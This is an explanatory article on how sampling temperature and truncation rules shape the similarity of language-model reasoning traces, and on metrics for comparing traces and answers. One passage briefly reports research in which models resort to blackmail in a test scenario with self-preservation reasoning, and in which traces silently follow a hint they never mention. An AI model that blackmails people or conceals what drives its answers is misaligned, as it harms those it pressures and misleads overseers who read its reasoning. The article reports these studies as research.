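# How temperature and sampling settings affect the similarity of language-model reasoning traces across runs

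## How sampling turns one prompt into many reasoning traces

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The draw usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different texts. When the text is an attempt to reason through a problem, these differences are relevant to understanding how the model works. The model may solve the problem in one way and vary only the wording, it may have several ways of solving it, or it may reach its answer by a process that the text barely describes.

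A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes between receiving a problem and stating its final answer. A run is one complete generation from a given model, prompt and settings. Ordinary chat models produce traces when the prompt asks for step-by-step working. Reasoning models produce them by default, because developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and their traces can be thousands of tokens long. The model generates both the trace and the answer token by token, and it computes each token of the answer with the problem and the whole trace as input.

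*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading one trace, as people normally do, is inadequate for understanding how a model reached an answer, because a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible traces and a single run is one sample from it.

### From scores to a chosen token

Researchers call the scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and temperature is a number T that divides every logit first. For a token i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

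pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Up to notation, this is the formula in Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. Only the gaps between logits matter. A token whose logit is one unit above a rival's is 7.4 times as probable as the rival at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.9 times at T = 1.5. No temperature changes the order of the tokens.

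At T = 1, temperature leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As T approaches zero, the top token gets all the probability, and as T grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software normally treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probability that two independent runs both pick a particular token is the square of that token's probability, so the probability that they pick the same token is the sum of the three squares.

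| Temperature | Probabilities of the three tokens | Two runs pick the same token | They still agree after ten such choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.77 | 0.069 (about 1 in 14) |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.51 | 0.0012 (about 1 in 830) |
| 1.5 | 0.563, 0.289, 0.148 | 0.42 | 0.00018 (about 1 in 5,600) |

Even at T = 0.5, where one token holds 87 percent of the probability, most pairs of runs diverge within ten choices. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 reduces the chance of a ten-token match by a factor of nearly 60, compared with less than 7 for raising it from 1 to 1.5.

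The calculation stops at the first point where the two runs differ, because after that each run builds on different text and comparing them position by position is no longer meaningful. Two traces that diverge at the fifth word may still make the same argument, so researchers score similarity of wording separately from similarity of meaning or method.

### Rules that discard unlikely tokens

Besides temperature, most systems offer a truncation rule, which removes some or all of the least likely tokens before sampling and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them would make no sense at any given point in a text, but their tiny probabilities add up. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) attributes the poor quality of text from unrestricted sampling to this "unreliable tail".

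Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, regardless of how probability is distributed among them. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when probability is spread across more tokens. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is one tenth, the cutoff is 0.08 when the top token has a probability of 0.8, and 0.005 when the top token has a probability of 0.05.

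Truncation can make runs more similar without changing the temperature. In the three-token example at T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 drops the third token because the first two have a combined probability of 0.91. This raises the chance that two runs agree from 0.51 to 0.61. At T = 1.5, the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.85, so top-p keeps all three and has no effect.

The order of temperature and truncation also matters. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature preserves their ranking, but top-p and min-p can keep different ones. By default, llama.cpp, a common engine for running open models, truncates first. In the example at T = 1.5, that order would remove the third token and raise agreement from 0.42 to 0.55.

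Default temperatures differ too. In July 2026, La Rosa found 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the programming references of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's model cards suggested 0.15. Two experiments run "at default settings" may sample from distributions that differ considerably in sharpness.

### Where two runs part

Unlike the three-token example, most steps in a real trace involve hardly any choice, so runs diverge mainly at the steps where more than one token is likely. Suppose one token has probability 0.999 at T = 1 and its only rival has 0.001. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the more likely token's probability only to 0.990, and two runs still agree at that step 98 percent of the time. If the probabilities at T = 1 are instead 0.6 and 0.4, two runs agree 57 percent of the time at T = 0.5, 52 percent at T = 1 and 51 percent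 at T = 1.5.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how often a model is certain or uncertain about its next token. They used entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads across more tokens. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, at T = 1 on problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition and collected more than a million tokens. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had more than 0.672. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a two-way choice at roughly 99.9 to 0.1, and 0.672 corresponds almost exactly to one at 60 to 40. The most certain tokens were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. The least certain included connecting words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose".

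These figures allow a rough estimate of how soon two traces diverge. If a fifth of the steps are about as uncertain as a 60–40 choice, fifty tokens contain ten such steps on average, and two runs make the same choice at all ten about once in 700 attempts. Two traces of a thousand tokens at T = 1 will practically never match word for word, so a mismatch alone is almost no evidence about how the model reasons.

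Even when a model is confident about the next token, a high enough temperature can shift much of the probability to the tail of unlikely tokens. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the next word in a sentence about rainbows, "light", has a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 and 34.4 percent at T = 3. In an extreme case, if one token has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 others, the tail has almost no probability at T = 0.7, about a quarter at T = 1.3, and more than 60 percent at T = 1.5. No real tail is this even, but the arithmetic makes it plausible that output can collapse quite suddenly a little above T = 1. La Rosa found such a collapse in six of thirteen open models at T = 1.3. In the fragile models that he also ran with truncation, every truncation rule recovered accuracy at that temperature.

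Some high-entropy choices can be unimportant. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a step where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's", so the entropy is high even though the choice doesn't matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing, and fewer than 10 percent helped plan the solution.

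Some open choices do affect the final answer, however. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) cut traces where entropy jumped most and where it rose least, then generated sixteen new continuations from each cut. The ratio of distinct final answers to continuations was 0.63 for cuts at the largest jumps and 0.47 for cuts where entropy rose least. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, presumably because a trace cut where entropy rose least still has many open choices ahead. Forking tokens, where a different choice sharply changes the likely outcome, are also a narrower class than uncertain tokens.

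### Sharpening tokens and sharpening traces

Lowering the temperature does not, in general, move a model towards its most probable trace. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. A lower temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, when that token is drawn, without accounting for what can follow.

Suppose a trace can begin with token A, which has probability 0.6, or token B, which has probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely endings, and B leads to only one. Each complete trace through A then has probability 0.06, while the trace through B has probability 0.4. The trace through B is the most probable, but greedy decoding still picks A because A is the more probable first token.

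Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share of A from 0.60 to 0.69. Squaring the probability of every complete trace and rescaling once instead lowers the share of A to 0.18. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods are not equivalent in general. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the endings that follow a token and then raises the sum to a power (for A, 0.6², or 0.36), whereas whole-trace sharpening raises each ending's probability to the power before adding (for A, ten times 0.06², or 0.036). Zhou and colleagues show that the two resulting distributions can have almost no overlap, even for texts of two tokens.

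In this example, lowering the temperature makes two runs less likely to produce the same complete trace. The probability falls from 0.196 at T = 1 to 0.143 at T = 0.5 and 0.097 at T = 0.1, because both runs become more likely to enter the branch with ten equally likely endings. Over the same range, the probability that they agree on the first token rises from 0.52 to 0.97. The effect at very low temperatures depends on an exact tie among the ten endings, which real models will seldom produce, and greedy decoding would break the tie and return the same trace every time. Still, the formula does not imply the familiar rule that a lower temperature gives more similar traces, so experiments have to establish it for each model and similarity measure.

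Whole-trace sharpening requires an approximate sampling method rather than a simple setting, because the constant that rescales the probabilities is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of a trace and accepts or rejects the change. It uses about 8.8 times as much compute as ordinary sampling, according to a figure cited in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026). *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the available samplers miss their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

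These samplers nonetheless behave differently from low-temperature sampling. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Zhou and colleagues measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B at 35.9 percent accuracy with ordinary sampling, 62.3 percent at T = 0.25, and 71.9 percent with their approximate sampler at the corresponding power. If the sampler misses its target, the last figure reflects that particular algorithm, not exact sharpening. The first two still show that, for this model, changing only the temperature took a typical run from failure to success.

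### Three hypotheses about the variation

A route is the sequence of intermediate results that leads a model to its answer, whether or not the written trace shows it. The simplest hypothesis about why traces vary is that the model has one fixed route for a given problem and varies only the words. If so, repeated runs should differ in phrasing and order of presentation but share the same key idea and intermediate results. Answers should almost always agree, and the same false steps should recur across runs. Raising the temperature should make the wording less similar without changing the route, as long as the text stays coherent.

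Alternatively, the model may draw from several routes with different probabilities. Zhou and colleagues describe reasoning this way, as a tree with long stretches where each token largely determines the next and a few branch points where, for instance, a proof goes by induction or by contradiction. If so, a large set of traces should fall into groups by method, and a second large set should divide among those groups in roughly the same shares. Answers should vary with method where different routes lead to different answers. Temperature should shift the shares, but the route that gains from a lower temperature need not be the one with the most probable trace, as the example of A and B shows.

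The third possibility is that the model determines its answer largely independently of the written trace. If so, the outcome distribution (the probabilities of the possible final answers, given the prompt and the trace so far) should be narrow before the trace begins and stay narrow throughout. Traces could differ in their claims and even their methods but still reach the same answer. Cutting a trace short or replacing one of its steps should have little effect on the answer.

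Some of these predictions overlap. If the wording varies across runs but the answer doesn't, the model may be following one fixed route, or its answer may not depend on the trace at all. Only altering the trace can distinguish the two, since changing an intermediate result should disrupt a model that relies on it. If different methods lead to the same answer, the model may have several routes, or its answer may again be independent of the trace, at least when the problem has one correct solution that every sound method reaches. Easy problems are therefore poor test cases. Whether traces count as one route or several also depends on how finely the experimenter divides methods.

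One hypothesis need not hold for a whole trace, because some parts of the text can have little effect on the answer while others influence it. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. In a separate experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, chose traces that never mentioned the hint, and inserted opening portions of those traces into prompts without the hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

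Identical output at temperature zero cannot distinguish between a fixed route, a favourite among several routes and a detached answer, because all three would produce the same trace on every run. In the earlier example, greedy decoding with a fixed rule for ties would always return the trace through A, even though the model gives 40 percent of its probability to B. The model computes those probabilities at every step whether or not the software samples from them. In practice, traces often differ between runs even at temperature zero because of hardware and software effects.

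The greedy path can also be fragile. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that appending random vectors with no learned content to a model's input can change the ranking of the first few tokens, which changing the temperature cannot do. The trace then follows a different branch.

Evidence about the hypotheses has to come from many runs at a temperature above zero. Only sampling at T = 1 without truncation draws from the model's own distribution. Macar and colleagues followed common practice in their blackmail tests by using T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Under such settings, the share of runs that take a given route depends on both the model and the settings.

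## Ways to measure how similar two traces are

Two traces can contradict each other even when they share nearly all their words, and they can make the same argument with almost no words in common. An invented problem shows how the common measures score such traces. Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with 20 dollars. How much change does she get?

| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Four pens cost 12 dollars. Ana paid 20 dollars. Her change is 8 dollars. |
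| Paraphrase | The whole purchase comes to $12. She handed over $20. That leaves $8 to give back. |
| Near-copy | Four pens cost 15 dollars. Ana paid 20 dollars. Her change is 8 dollars. |

All three traces reach the correct answer. The near-copy differs from the original in one number, which makes its argument invalid, because 20 minus 15 is 5.

### Overlap in wording

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. If numbers count as words, the original and the near-copy share 11 of 13 words and score 0.85. The original and the paraphrase share only three of 24 words ("12", "20" and "8") and score 0.13.

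Jaccard ignores how often a word occurs. TF-IDF multiplies each word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word, and then compares the two traces' weighted counts. The score therefore depends on the collection. If the collection consists of all runs on one problem, a word that appears in every run gets a weight of zero. This helps by removing the names in the question, but it also removes any intermediate result that every run reaches. If the collection covers many problems, "Ana" and "pens" are rare words with large weights, so any two runs on this problem get a high similarity score.

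Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity. When edits are counted in words, the near-copy is one substitution away from the original (similarity 0.93), and the paraphrase is fourteen edits away (0.13). The measure is very sensitive to word order, because a paragraph that moves from the start of a trace to the end counts as a long deletion plus a long insertion.

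BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at sequences of one to four words. For each length n, it takes the share pₙ of one text's sequences that also occur in the other, and combines them as

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ Σ log pₙ)

where BP is a penalty that applies if the first text is shorter than the second. The near-copy scores 0.78 against the original. The paraphrase scores zero, since it doesn't share even a two-word sequence with it.

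Renze and Guven used all these measures in their temperature study, along with a plain word-count comparison and an embedding score. These measures are good for detecting repeated text across runs, but they can't show whether the runs make the same argument.

### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. SBERT produces one vector for a whole text. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The paraphrase should score much higher on this measure than on word overlap, because the model represents "paid" and "handed over" similarly.

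Cosine similarity would probably still rank a near-copy that reverses a statement's meaning above a faithful restatement. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found the same problem in two small test collections. In one, with eight examples of each kind, cosine ranked the reversal above the restatement in every comparison. In the other, it ranked only 27 percent of comparisons correctly, where guessing would get 50. This is partly because people reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. The reversals therefore had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.715 with their source, compared with about 0.062 for the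 faithful restatements.

Embedding similarity is even less reliable for traces that contain arithmetic. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and found that numbers with digits in common often received more similar vectors than numbers close in value. These models treat numbers as strings of characters, so 12 and 15 can receive similar vectors because both are short and begin with 1.

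BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts. Each token gets a vector that reflects its context and is matched to the token in the other text with the highest cosine similarity. The average similarity of these matches is P when matching from one text and R when matching from the other, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Raw scores are often close to the top of the scale even for unrelated sentences, so users often rescale them against a baseline. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) uses BERTScore without rescaling to measure how stable traces are. Its scores can rank models, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that two traces are 90 percent alike.

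A single vector for a whole trace also hides differences between steps. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to six models in seven languages and kept only pairs of traces with correct answers. They scored each pair with one cosine similarity for the whole text and with a structural score that, like BERTScore, finds matches between the two texts, first by sentence and then by step. A third score measures order. For pairs of steps in one trace, it takes the share whose matches appear in the same order in the other trace and subtracts the share whose matches appear in reverse order.

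The whole-text and structural scores often disagreed. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-text cosine, 52 to 67 percent were outside the top quarter by structural score, compared with the 75 percent expected if the scores were unrelated. Bilingual readers who had not seen the scores rated 120 pairs for equivalent reasoning. Their ratings correlated with the structural score at 0.37 for English and Chinese and 0.44 for English and Spanish, and hardly at all with the whole-text cosine. This is decent evidence for matching steps, though it comes from one model's traces in different languages. Sun and colleagues did not rerun an identical prompt, but they also compared English traces for a question and its English paraphrase, and the two scores still disagreed about as often.

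Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, strip away more of the surface. A language model first reduces each trace to a list of step summaries. If the shorter list has m steps a₁ … aₘ and the longer one has steps bⱼ, the divergence is

D = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

A trace that only spells out the other in more detail gets a low divergence, so a wrong turn that appears only in the longer trace doesn't raise the divergence either. Ju and colleagues used several measures to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems, and a language model judged whether the two used different strategies. It judged the strategies different in 53 percent of the pairs picked by this divergence, 48 percent of those picked by embeddings of whole summaries, 40 percent of those picked by embeddings of the full text, and 27 percent of random pairs. The five-point gap between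 the first two could easily be chance, but summarising before comparing seems to help.

### Claims and contradictions

Cosine similarity can miss contradictions because a statement and its denial have similar embeddings. Entailment models, which are built for natural language inference, estimate the probabilities that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses one to compare sampled traces with a main trace. For each step of the main trace, the method averages the probability that the sampled traces contradict it, then adds up these averages, weighted by each step's importance to the answer. A higher total means less consistent reasoning.

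Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose checking implication in both directions. The distance between two claims c and c′ is

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

Implication has to be checked in both directions, because "the pens cost 12 dollars" implies "the pens cost more than 10 dollars" but the reverse doesn't hold. The method then aligns the two lists of claims in order so that the total penalty is as low as possible, counting 1 for each unmatched claim, and divides that total by the length of the longer list.

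Suppose an entailment model gives a probability of 0.9 in each direction to every matching pair of claims in the original and the paraphrase, 1 to identical claims, and 0 to the pair "12 dollars" and "15 dollars". The embedding column gives the order that the evidence above suggests, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Pair | Jaccard | Edit similarity | BLEU | Embedding cosine | Claim alignment |
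|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and near-copy | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 | highest | 0.67 |
| Original and paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | somewhat lower | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase and near-copy | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 | somewhat lower | 0.60 |

Only claim alignment puts the paraphrase closest to the original, and only because the traces are short. In a trace with n claims, one contradicted claim adds 1/n to the distance, while imperfect recognition of paraphrase adds 0.1 at any length. With more than ten claims, claim alignment therefore puts the near-copy closer. For traces of realistic length, a count of contradictions is needed as well as the average.

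### Labels for the method

Two traces can also make quite different claims and still rely on the same key idea. To compare methods, researchers label each trace by its method and check whether the labels match. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines the labels separately for each problem, from human-written solutions. One problem involves counting the towers of eight cubes that can be built from a set of nine. One solution splits the count into three cases. Another uses the fact that each tower of eight determines which cube is left over, so there are as many towers of eight as of nine.

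A language model can compare traces more cheaply. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 summarised pairs of traces and rated their strategies on a six-point scale from "almost identical" to "totally different". But labels don't show errors of execution. All three pen traces multiply and then subtract, so they would get the same label.

### Agreement between answers

Answers are much easier to compare. The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, which Şenol and colleagues use. If K runs on a problem give answers a₁ … a_K, it is

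2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} 1[aᵢ = aⱼ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) instead takes the share of runs that give the most frequent answer. Shukla and colleagues use normalised answer entropy. If p is the distribution of answers over m different answers and H(p) is its entropy, their consensus score is

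C = 1 − H(p) / log(max(2, m))

which is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when the answers are evenly spread.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard for reruns at temperature zero. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw text, is the percentage of questions on which all N runs produce exactly the same characters. TARa@N is the percentage on which all N extracted answers match. A model that always gives the same answer to a question but varies the wording can score 100 percent on TARa@N and zero on TARr@N.

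These measures can disagree considerably. For example, 12 of 16 runs might answer "8", while the other four either all answer "5" or give four different answers.

| Measure | Other four agree | Other four all differ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most frequent answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Normalised entropy score | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| All 16 runs agree | no | no |

The entropy score rises when the answers become more scattered, because the number of different answers also affects the denominator. A fixed set of options avoids this problem, but open-ended questions have no such set. The weakness of total agreement is that it falls as N grows. If each run independently gives the usual answer 95 percent of the time, two runs agree about 90 percent of the time and ten runs all agree about 60 percent of the time.

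These scores also depend on the program that extracts the answers. Şenol and colleagues first compared whole responses, so "The answer is 30." and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as a disagreement. As a result, the measured consistency of any model that varied its phrasing fell almost to zero.

### Comparing only traces with the same answer

Traces that reach different answers will normally differ in their reasoning too, so an average over all pairs mixes disagreement about the answer with disagreement about how to get there. Conditional reasoning stability, which Shukla and colleagues propose as one part of a larger score, separates the two. The procedure samples 16 runs at a temperature above zero, finds the most common answer, and discards every run that gives another one. It then splits the remaining traces into claims, puts numbers, units and variable names into a standard form, and aligns the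 claims by two-way entailment as described above. Where a claim is a calculation, a symbolic check takes precedence over the entailment model. With n traces left, the score is

D = 1 − 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where d(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) is the alignment distance between two traces. If fewer than two traces support the most common answer, the system gives no verdict.

High consensus with low stability could mean that different lines of reasoning reach the same answer or that the answer doesn't depend on the trace, and the score can't distinguish between the two. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two sound proofs can differ. Their alignment also requires claims to come in the same order, so a trace scores lower if it does independent calculations in a different order.

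Nobody has yet shown that the score works. Shukla and colleagues describe a pilot on 100 problems and a preregistered study with 2,400 hand-labelled responses to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. One hypothesis is that stability will detect unsupported answers missed by answer entropy. They report no results from the pilot or the study, and the entries for the new score in their results table are marked "planned".

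Wang and Yang (2026) tested a closely related measure in *The Consistency Illusion*. They had three agents running on the same model answer medical questions, and compared the reasoning only of agents that chose the majority answer. The measure scores a pair of steps −1 if an entailment model finds a contradiction between them, and otherwise uses the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It then matches each step to the highest-scoring step in the other trace. On the MedThink-Bench questions, one round of debate reduced the rate of contradicted steps from 0.144 to 0.054, but the agents' reasoning also became less similar, with average embedding similarity falling from 0.801 to 0.769.

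The evidence that the score matches human judgments of similarity is weak. On 50 pairs rated by three annotators, it correlated with their judgments at 0.26, and the embedding part alone did slightly better, at 0.31. Wang and Yang attribute the low correlations to the narrow range of scores in the sample, which is plausible. The formula can also miss contradictions, because it applies the penalty before choosing each step's best match. A contradicted step can therefore be matched with a different sentence that doesn't contradict it. For example, "Four pens cost 15 dollars" could be matched with "Ana paid 20 dollars" and avoid the −1 penalty.

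Discarding runs or questions also changes what the average covers. After the debate, no two agents agreed on 14 percent of the MedThink-Bench questions, so those questions were dropped. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about them, the contradiction rate was higher after debate than among agents that had never debated. Similarly, if a higher temperature makes more runs depart from the majority answer, the conditional scores at the two temperatures cover different selections of runs, and probably different problems.

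### What to compare a score with

A raw similarity of 0.8 means little until it is set against pairs that ought to score low. Sun and colleagues estimate a floor from sentences in traces of different questions, and a ceiling from sentences and their translations. They then rescale each cosine as

(cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. With a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.95, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.40. For reruns in one language, faithful rewordings could supply the ceiling. Even then, the levels changed when Sun and colleagues switched embedding models, while their finding about rankings held. It is safer to report that one set of traces is more alike than another than to report how alike they are.

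Comparing traces of different problems shows how much similarity comes from the general style of mathematical prose, but not how much comes from the problem itself. Anyone who works out Ana's change, for example, will probably mention 12, 20 and 8. Comparing different models' traces of the same problem accounts for this. If two runs of one model are no more alike than runs of two different models, their similarity isn't evidence of an approach specific to that model.

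Trace length affects every measure, but in different directions. A trace with 100 distinct words can't have a Jaccard similarity above 0.33 with one that has 300. Claim alignment penalizes every extra claim, while Ju and colleagues' divergence measure ignores extra steps. A sampling setting that makes traces longer can therefore look like one that makes the reasoning more varied. Comparing only traces of similar length corrects for this. When Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis on pairs with equal numbers of steps, the disagreement between their two scores shrank by only 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points in the three evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6.

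Text copied from the question also inflates similarity. *PLDiv* (2026) points out that different solution paths usually share the problem statement and the final answer and diverge in between. If the original and the paraphrase both began by repeating the sentence about Ana and her pens, their Jaccard similarity would rise from 0.13 to 0.45 with no change in the reasoning. Researchers should remove copied text and the final answer before scoring. Deleting whole copied phrases is better than deleting every word that occurs in the question, because the reasoning steps use the question's numbers.

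### How much a few runs can show

Many experiments generate only two or three runs per problem. Two runs give a single match or mismatch. Şenol and colleagues chose three as the smallest number that can separate occasional from constant disagreement, but do not claim that it gives precise estimates. With three runs, pairwise agreement on a problem can only be 0, ⅓ or 1. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time, three runs will all give that answer about 73 percent of the time, and the problem will look perfectly stable.

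Average pairwise agreement over many problems can be estimated from only two runs per problem, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. For each problem, that value is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. Two runs on each of 1,000 problems are enough to estimate the average to within about three percentage points, provided the problems are a random sample of the kind being studied. Small samples of runs underestimate entropy on average, because they miss rare answers.

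More runs also produce more pairs (3 from three runs, 120 from sixteen), but the pairs aren't independent, because each trace appears in several of them. One unusual trace among sixteen affects 15 of the 120 scores. To account for a similar overlap, Sun and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling whole questions rather than single pairs.

A few runs are least useful for finding rare routes. A route that the model takes 10 percent of the time will be absent from three runs 73 percent of the time and from sixteen runs 19 percent of the time. Bringing the risk of missing such a route below 5 percent takes 29 runs, and measuring its share of runs with any accuracy takes far more.

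## What temperature and other sampling settings do to traces

In one of the larger early experiments on temperature, Renze and Guven tested nine chat models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on multiple-choice questions in science, law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. All nine took a 100-question exam at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam over that range and was the only model tested above 1. Its text became incoherent and its accuracy reached zero at about T = 1.6.

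For every model, prompt style and subject, the ten responses became less similar as temperature rose. Similarity fell gradually up to T = 1 and rapidly above that. Five of the six measures compare wording and the sixth compares embeddings, so this is good evidence that the text varies more, but weak evidence about whether the reasoning does.

Average accuracy hardly changed up to T = 1. For GPT-3.5 on the 1,000 questions, a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores differ, gave p = 0.403. But this test assumes independent groups, and here the same questions appear at every temperature. With eleven independent groups and no real effect, the test statistic should average about 10. On the 100-question exam it was below 4 for seven of the nine models, as expected when scores vary far more between easy and hard questions than for any other reason. The test would therefore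 miss a small but consistent change, and most of the models did show a slight decline. The results rule out only a large effect on these models.

A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. On two of the ten subject exams, LSAT analytical reasoning and SAT mathematics, GPT-3.5's scores differed significantly between temperatures, although the averages stayed similar. The differences came from T = 0, where the model tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. Suppose it answers one question correctly in 60 percent of runs at T = 1 and another in 40 percent. At T = 0 the first may score 100 percent and the second zero, so the average is 50 percent at both temperatures. Only the runs at T = 1 show that the model can get either question right or wrong.

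The average is flat, but results differ between kinds of model. Zhou and colleagues' base model, which was not trained as a chat assistant, gained 26 percentage points when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25. Chat models probably already have sharper distributions, so the same change alters fewer of their choices.

### What "diversity" refers to

Later papers usually report diversity instead of similarity, and they use "diversity" for several different quantities. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) measures how little word sequences repeat within a single text, so its scores don't show how much two runs on the same question differ. On a set of science questions, the score under top-p sampling stayed at about 0.63 up to T = 1, then rose to 0.73 at T = 1.5 and 1.00 at T = 2. Accuracy fell as the score rose. A score of 1.00 means that practically no phrase recurs, which is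 more typical of random words than of a sensible explanation.

A diversity score that pools responses to many problems can also mislead, because the problems themselves differ. A model that writes exactly the same trace every time it sees a given problem will still look diverse. Testing whether a model has more than one way of solving a problem requires repeated runs on the same prompt.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) generated 100 traces for each test problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that they had trained further on worked solutions. They counted the distinct final answers and the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and compared the traces' embeddings. Counting distinct sequences of operations comes closer to comparing methods than counting words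 does, though a trace with an arithmetic slip may also count as a new sequence.

Variety fell on all three measures as the model trained longer. By the end of training, the model placed most of its probability on one answer and one line of reasoning for each problem. These experiments usually used T = 0.8, top-p = 0.9 and top-k = 50, so the loss of variety came from training. Two models at the same temperature can therefore differ greatly in how much their traces vary.

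None of these experiments measured how similar a current reasoning model's long traces are at different temperatures. They used chat models or small open models, mostly on problems that take a few hundred tokens to solve. Tan and colleagues included a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the comparison they describe is of its accuracy.

### Whether a higher temperature finds more solutions

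An indirect way to look for useful variety is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share ρ of its runs, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

For a given average accuracy, a model's average pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, depends on how evenly its successes are spread across problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90 percent of runs and another in 10 percent. Its average accuracy is 50 percent, and its average pass@4 is 67 percent. If it solved both problems in 50 percent of runs, its accuracy would be the same but its pass@4 would be 94 percent. Dang and colleagues found that further training pushed the success rates of individual problems towards 0 or 100 percent.

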